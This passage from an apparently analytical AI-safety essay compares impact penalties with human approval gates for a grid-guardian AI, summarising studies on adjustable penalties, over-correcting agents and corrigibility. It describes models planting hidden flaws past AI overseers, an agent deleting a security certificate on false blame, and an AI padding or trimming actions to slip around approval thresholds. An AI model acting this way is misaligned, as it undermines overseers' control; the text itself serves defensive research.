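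The company that built the AI is a poor choice as the only approver because it has a commercial interest in the system looking useful, and it already influences what every other approver reads. Hackenburg and colleagues warned that the makers of persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Only one of the 21 permission designs that Michael and Roesner surveyed treats the AI's provider as a possible threat.

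Some approvers may have an interest in refusing. Schulman considered this the most serious flaw in his own proposal. He expected that once regulators were involved, groups would press them to stop AI from doing work it should be allowed to do. He gave the example of the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied to keep them. A government could require approval for harmless actions to protect jobs, and the extra requests would use up attention that approvers need for dangerous ones.

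### Requiring several approvers

Requiring more than one person to agree makes misuse harder, because a dishonest approver must find accomplices. It also changes how often honest mistakes get through. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts 40% of unjustified regional cuts, about the rate at which Yan's participants accepted overreaching actions, and wrongly refuses 5% of justified ones. If their mistakes are independent, a refused cut is worth zero and waiting costs nothing, the rules compare as follows:

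| Rule | Unjustified cuts approved | Justified cuts approved | Expected value if the chance of an attack is 0.8 | Expected value if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 100% | 100% | 600 | −150 |
| One approver | 40% | 95% | 636 | 89 |
| Any two of three | 35% | 99% | 673 | 120 |
| Both of two | 16% | 90% | 631 | 176 |
| All three | 6% | 86% | 610 | 205 |

Requiring all three approvers to agree works best when most of the AI's proposals are wrong. When most are right, that rule blocks too many good ones, and requiring only two to agree works better. A majority rule also causes fewer delays when an approver is unavailable. If each approver has a 90% chance of answering within two minutes, there is only a 73% chance that all three will, but a 97% chance that at least two will.

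The benefit of requiring several approvers depends heavily on their independence. If 30% of unjustified proposals would convince anyone who relied on the AI's account, three approvers who all rely on it will accept at least 30% of them, even if all three must sign. Each approver may also read less carefully because they believe the others are checking. The organization could reduce both problems by giving the approvers different evidence and having each record an answer before seeing the others'. For example, one might look at the sensors, another might read the maintenance log, and a third might call the hospitals.

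If a guardian has a worldwide mandate, its approvers might represent several governments, which would make it harder for one government to turn the guardian against its rivals. But if approval had to be unanimous, a government behind an attack could veto the response to it. A majority rule would remove that veto, but it would also let some governments approve a drastic action on the territory of another that objects.

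The rule for stopping an action can differ from the rule for starting it. The grid might require two of three approvers to agree to a blackout but let any one of them end it. This makes sense if a false alarm is the main danger, because one person who recognizes the mistake can restore power. But if the attack is real and the blackout is the defence, a saboteur would need to deceive or bribe only one approver to end it.

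## Do penalties and authorization work better together?

Even well-chosen approvers see only the actions sent to them for approval, but an impact penalty can restrain the smaller actions they don't see. Designers can combine penalties and authorization by using the impact measure to rank what the AI asks people about, applying a penalty to actions too small to need approval, or using human oversight to set the penalty's strength.

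### Ranking the questions

The first combination is Yudkowsky's fallback, in which the AI would report a plan's large effects to the operators before acting. It would predict the plan's effects, measure each against the baseline, leave out those that people have already accepted, and list the rest from largest to smallest, down to some cut-off. Since nothing is subtracted from the AI's objective, the designers don't need a penalty weight.

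In the grid example, the regional cut's impact of 400 might consist of 220 for homes without power, 110 for hospitals on generators, 50 for stopped trains, 19 for water pumps and 1 for a patient on a home ventilator. With a cut-off of 10, the operator would not read about the patient, who might die. Ranking effects by size saves attention only if large effects are usually the important ones.

The measure must also exclude effects that nobody can foresee. Weather is chaotic, so any power cut eventually changes where it rains. If the measure counted such changes, every plan would get an enormous impact score.

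Designers can use a gate to determine whether the AI has to ask for approval and a ranking to determine what it mentions first when it asks.

### A penalty below the threshold

Designers can also apply a penalty to actions below the impact threshold and have people decide on those above it. The table shows how the grid AI would score its options if it estimated a 0.8 probability of an attack and applied the penalty to every action.

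| Action | Value before the penalty | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolate one substation | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Cut off the region | 600 | 200 | −600 |

With λ at 1, isolating the substation scores 30, which is better than watching. Its impact of 10 is below the threshold of 100, so the AI goes ahead without approval. The regional cut goes to the approver, and the AI can isolate the substation while it waits for a decision.

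If the approver allows the cut, the AI must stop applying the penalty to it. With the penalty, the cut would score −600 at λ = 3, and the AI would isolate the substation instead of making the authorized cut. Even if the AI were certain of the attack, the score would rise only to −300. The approver has already weighed the blackout against the attack, so a further penalty would count the same harm twice.

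The AI shouldn't use the penalty to decide which large actions to propose, either. If it put the probability of an attack at 0.6, the cut would be worth 300 and isolating the substation would be worth 40, both before the penalty. At λ = 1, the penalty would lower those values to −100 and 30. An AI that used the lower values to choose its proposals would never mention the cut, and the operator wouldn't know there was a decision to make. The AI should therefore use the values before the penalty to decide whether to ask.

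Waiving the penalty makes λ much easier to choose. When the penalty controlled the regional cut, the designers needed a λ between about 1.4 and 1.8 to set the AI's confidence threshold for acting between 80% and 90%. If people decide on the cut, any λ below 4 still lets the AI isolate a substation.

The waiver should cover only the specific effects the approver allowed. If it covered any 400 units of impact, the AI could cut off a different region of the same size without penalty. The penalty remains useful for every other effect while the AI carries out the approved action. For example, a quicker way to make the cut might be worth 610 instead of 600 but also black out part of a neighbouring town, adding 30 units of impact. At λ = 3, the penalty for that extra impact lowers the quicker method's score to 520, so the AI chooses the method that affects only the approved region.

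### Letting oversight set the penalty

A fixed λ is the designers' guess about how cautious an AI needs to be. The adjustable penalty that Overman and Bayati proposed corrects the guess as results come in. It also avoids a practical difficulty with attainable utility preservation (AUP), which needs a reward function for each auxiliary goal. Designers seldom have these for something like a language model that edits software, so overseers, such as smaller models or safety checks, score each action instead. The penalty is:

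$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

Here $q_i(s,a)$ is overseer $i$'s score for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $a_0$ is a cautious baseline action. The agent takes the action that maximizes $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is the agent's own estimate of the action's value.

The overseers don't have to agree on which action is best, because the penalty measures only how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the baseline. But like AUP, the penalty has the drawback of counting higher scores as well as lower ones. If an overseer rates a thorough software repair as safer than a minimal one, its higher score adds to the penalty on the thorough repair.

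The method raises λ whenever the loss $\ell_t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above the target $\alpha$, and lowers it whenever the loss is below. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{k=0}^{t}\ell_k \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar{\lambda}-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight, $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment, and $\bar{\lambda}$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. The proof rests on the fact that λ keeps a running total of how far losses have exceeded the target. Once λ reaches $\bar{\lambda}$, the agent takes only the baseline action, which causes no loss, so the total stops growing. The last term shrinks as decisions accumulate, leaving only the target.

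In the grid example, $\bar{\lambda}$ is 4. If λ starts at 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the last term is $31/(t+1)$. With a target of 5%, the guarantee allows a total loss of up to 81 over 1,000 decisions, with 50 from the target and 31 from the time λ may take to adjust. If a loss of 1 represents an unjustified regional blackout, 81 blackouts are far too many. Overman and Bayati acknowledged that their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

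The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets, but every action except the baseline must receive some penalty, because raising λ has no effect on a penalty of zero. The method also needs the true loss after each action, although limited delays and random errors that average out to zero matter little in the long run.

The hardest condition for a guardian to meet is that the baseline action causes no loss. If the grid AI watches during a real attack, the attack causes damage. If the method counts this damage as a loss, it raises λ, which makes the AI even more likely to watch next time.

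### How well the adjustable penalty worked

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal repair, a fuller one and a thorough one. The minimal repair was the baseline. The method assumed that a repair was worth more if the model had more steps to work on it. With 50% probability, the experimenters secretly told the model to hide a security flaw in the thorough repair. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each repair after seeing it alongside four random files from the project.

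For comparison, the last column of the table shows how many problems a rule would solve if it ignored the overseers and chose at random between the minimal and the thorough repair. The proportion of each is set so that the same share of flawed repairs gets through. These figures are calculated from the published results.

| Rule | Flawed repairs chosen | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
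|---|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The method kept flawed repairs close to or below each target, but the overseers' scores added only about one to four solved problems out of 300 compared with random choice. Most of the safety came from adjusting λ, which required feedback after every choice on whether the repair contained a planted flaw. An organization using the method would often not have that feedback.

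An earlier version of the test gave the overseers specific jobs, such as looking for dangerous code or unnecessary changes. With a target of 5%, the method blocked 78.7% of attempts to plant a flaw, but it fell back on the baseline in 66.5% of all problems. Falling back at random equally often would have blocked at least 66.5% of the attempts, so these overseers helped but were far from reliable.

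The method reduced reward less in text-based games that score players for ethical violations. In one game, a target of 10% reduced the agent's violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, while its average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, violations fell from 30% to 8.2% and reward fell from 435 to 332. With a target of 5%, violations were just over 6% in both games, probably because 100 steps were too few for λ to settle.

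An adjustable AUP weight is most useful when risk changes. Overman and Bayati simulated an agent crossing land where wildlife was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. With a fixed weight, the agent harmed wildlife on 22.5% of its steps and earned a reward of 62. With an adjustable weight, it harmed wildlife on 22.9% and earned 70, because it could be careful in summer and move more freely in winter.

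All the overseers in the language-model experiments were AI systems, but people could also help set the weight λ. A simple design would count each refusal at an authorization gate as a loss of 1 and each approval as a loss of 0. With a target of 5% and $\eta$ at 0.1, a refusal would raise λ by 0.095 and an approval would lower it by 0.005.

However, inattentive approvals would weaken the penalty under this design. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of individual requests. At that rate, λ would fall by about 0.2 for every 100 requests, whether users had good reason to approve them or had stopped reading. Results from planted test cases or later audits would be a better basis for adjusting λ than approvals.

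### Changing the agent or stopping the action

A penalty changes what an agent is inclined to do, while a gate stops the action regardless. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared a written rule with gates in a study of agents falsely accused of making mistakes. The rule was an instruction rather than a numerical penalty, but both work by influencing the agent's decisions.

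Each of the 365 tasks began with correct work the agent had inherited or just finished. A message, a file or a misleading symptom then suggested that this work had caused a problem. The agent could not get the evidence needed to settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol recognized that no replacement was available and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

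Across 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% to about 60%. Mao and colleagues call this over-correction. They then tested three remedies on two of the models, each running in four different agent programs:

- The written rule told the agent not to undo verified work without new evidence that it could check.
- The gate on irreversible actions blocked deletions, rollbacks and similar commands until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action a second time.
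- The signal-triggered gate worked the same way but switched on only when the agent's recent messages suggested that it was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence.

| Remedy | Runs in which the agent accepted blame | Runs in which the agent damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Written rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Signal-triggered gate | 18.5% | 10.8% |

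The written rule did most to stop agents from accepting blame, while the gates did slightly more to prevent damage. This suggests that a rule and a gate could work well together, though the study didn't test that combination. The signal-triggered gate did about one percentage point better than the always-on gate, even though it covered fewer situations, but the difference may be due to chance. Mao and colleagues also built the signal-triggered gate to detect the same failures that their tests measured, and a guardian's designers might not know which failures to look for.

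Every accusation in the study was false, so an agent that never changed anything would have had a perfect score. The results therefore don't show how often the remedies would block a needed correction. A second confirmation is also weak protection if it comes from the user who made the false accusation. A different person, or someone who has seen different evidence, should confirm the action.

The study is a reason to require human approval before a guardian AI removes protections or takes other large actions. A saboteur who can't break into the grid might instead get the AI to remove its own defences by convincing it that they caused the last blackout.

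### Ranking deference above low impact

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes building both methods into the agent's objective and ranking them. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five aims, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of its scores on these aims, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for failing to defer.

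In the basic model, the agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a person to either allow the action or switch it off. Its deference score is +1 if it waits and −1 if it does anything else. If $w_1$ to $w_5$ are the weights in order and $B$ is the largest possible gain or loss from the task, the main conditions are

$$w_1 > w_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_4 + B\,w_5, \qquad w_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}w_4 + B\,w_5$$

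In the grid example, $B$ is 900. If the weights are 1 for the task, 2,000 for low impact and 2,100 for truthfulness, deference needs a weight above 4,000. Acting without asking would then lower the AI's score by more than 8,000 compared with waiting, far more than it could gain by saving the grid.

Nayebi proved that such an agent always waits for a person when it can, whatever information each of them has. It therefore avoids a weakness of agents that calculate whether asking is worthwhile, which ask too rarely when they are overconfident. The guarantee is exact if the agent has the intended objective and pursues it perfectly. If designers can only approximate these conditions, the chance of failure is at most proportional to the size of the errors.

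Deferring to people doesn't ensure a good result. Nayebi showed that an agent can be fully corrigible and still do harm on average, because the person may allow harmful actions. To prove that people benefit overall, Nayebi assumed that the person always switches the agent off when the available evidence suggests that acting would be worse. Anthropic's testers were far from meeting this assumption, since they refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The proof also assumes that switching the agent off does no harm on average, which may be false for a guardian during an attack.

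The ranking has no impact threshold, so the grid AI would wait for permission even to isolate a substation. Exempting small actions from deference wouldn't be enough, because low impact also ranks above the task and the AI would still watch rather than take any action with a noticeable impact. A guardian could instead use Nayebi's ranking above the threshold, where deference matters most, and an ordinary weighted penalty below it.

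Nayebi also proved that no general procedure can determine whether an agent will remain corrigible after an attacker modifies it. This is a good reason to keep a gate outside the agent as well, since an attacker who changes the agent's objective would still have to get past the gate.

### One mistake can defeat both

If the penalty and the gate use the same impact estimator, one error can disable both. If the estimator rates the regional cut at 90 instead of 400, the cut passes the gate and its penalty shrinks. It then scores 510 at λ = 1 and 330 at λ = 3, and the AI makes the cut immediately in both cases.

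The penalty and the approval gate could use separate estimators of an action's impact. If each estimator misses 10% of large actions and their errors are independent, both miss only 1% of them. But if half of each estimator's misses come from a shared cause, such as an outdated map of the grid's backup lines, both miss about 5%. For the grid, the gate could use billing records to count the customers behind each circuit breaker, while the penalty uses a model's prediction of the effects. If the two estimates differ widely, the AI should ask for approval.

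A correct penalty can still be too weak to make up for a faulty gate. If the gate rates the cut's impact at 90 but the penalty uses the correct value of 400, the cut scores 200 at λ = 1, and the AI makes it without approval. The penalty prevents the cut only when λ is above about 1.4. Because the AI doesn't apply the penalty to approved actions, the designers can safely set λ to 3, which prevents the unapproved cut without blocking approved ones.

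Raising λ can also compensate for overseers who notice a danger only faintly. Overman and Bayati showed that λ is certain to be high enough once it reaches $G/\kappa$, where $G$ is the most the agent could gain by departing from the baseline and $\kappa$ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action at λ = 1. If the overseers' scores for harmful actions differ from the baseline by only a fifth as much, λ may need to be five times as high, which also discourages more good actions. No value of λ will help if the overseers see no difference at all.

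### Crowding at the threshold

An approval gate gives an AI a reason to choose actions just below the threshold, since it can take them without waiting or risking a refusal. This can happen even if the gate adds up the impact of small steps to stop the AI from splitting up a large action. This incentive also makes errors in the impact estimates more harmful, because an AI that searches many plans for one rated just under the threshold will tend to find plans whose impact the estimator has rated too low.

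A penalty can discourage harmful actions that fall below the approval threshold, because it grows with impact there too. Cutting off a large district might be worth 200 and have an impact of 99. With only an approval gate, the AI would prefer this to isolating a substation and could do it without asking. A penalty weight of λ = 1 would not change that preference, since the district cut would score 101 and the substation 30. At λ = 3, they would score −97 and 10, so the AI would isolate the substation instead.

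However, waiving the penalty for approved actions gives the AI the opposite incentive. At λ = 3, the district cut carries a penalty of 297. If the AI added a little needless disruption to bring the impact to 101 and got approval, it would incur no penalty. It could also include several small disruptions in one large proposal to avoid a penalty for each.

If the AI could also request approval for actions below the threshold, and approval waived the penalty for those too, it would have no reason to enlarge an action. Approvers would receive more requests, but they could see each action at its natural size. They should also be able to reject individual parts of a proposal, so that the AI gains nothing by adding unnecessary ones.

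### Relying on the other safeguard

People may neglect one safeguard because they trust the other. Designers who know that a person reviews large actions may put less effort into choosing λ, and approvers who know about the penalty may assume it has already removed the bad proposals. This may be why the people who wrote permission rules in Yan's experiment approved more overreaching actions when asked.

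Misplaced trust in the penalty would greatly reduce the expected value in the grid case. Suppose the AI estimates a 0.8 probability of an attack when the true probability is 0.3, and isolates a substation whenever the operator refuses the regional cut. If the operator allows every justified cut and refuses 60% of unjustified ones, the expected value is about 119. If the operator trusts the penalty and so refuses only 40% of unjustified cuts, the value falls to about 29. The penalty can't make up the difference, because it no longer applies once the operator approves the cut.

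Operators should know that the penalty hasn't screened the proposals they receive. The organization can test each safeguard separately. Test requests planted among the real ones would measure how well operators review proposals. A simulation in which the approver approves everything would show what the AI proposes when only its own objective restrains it. Running the simulation without the approval requirement would show which large actions the penalty prevents.
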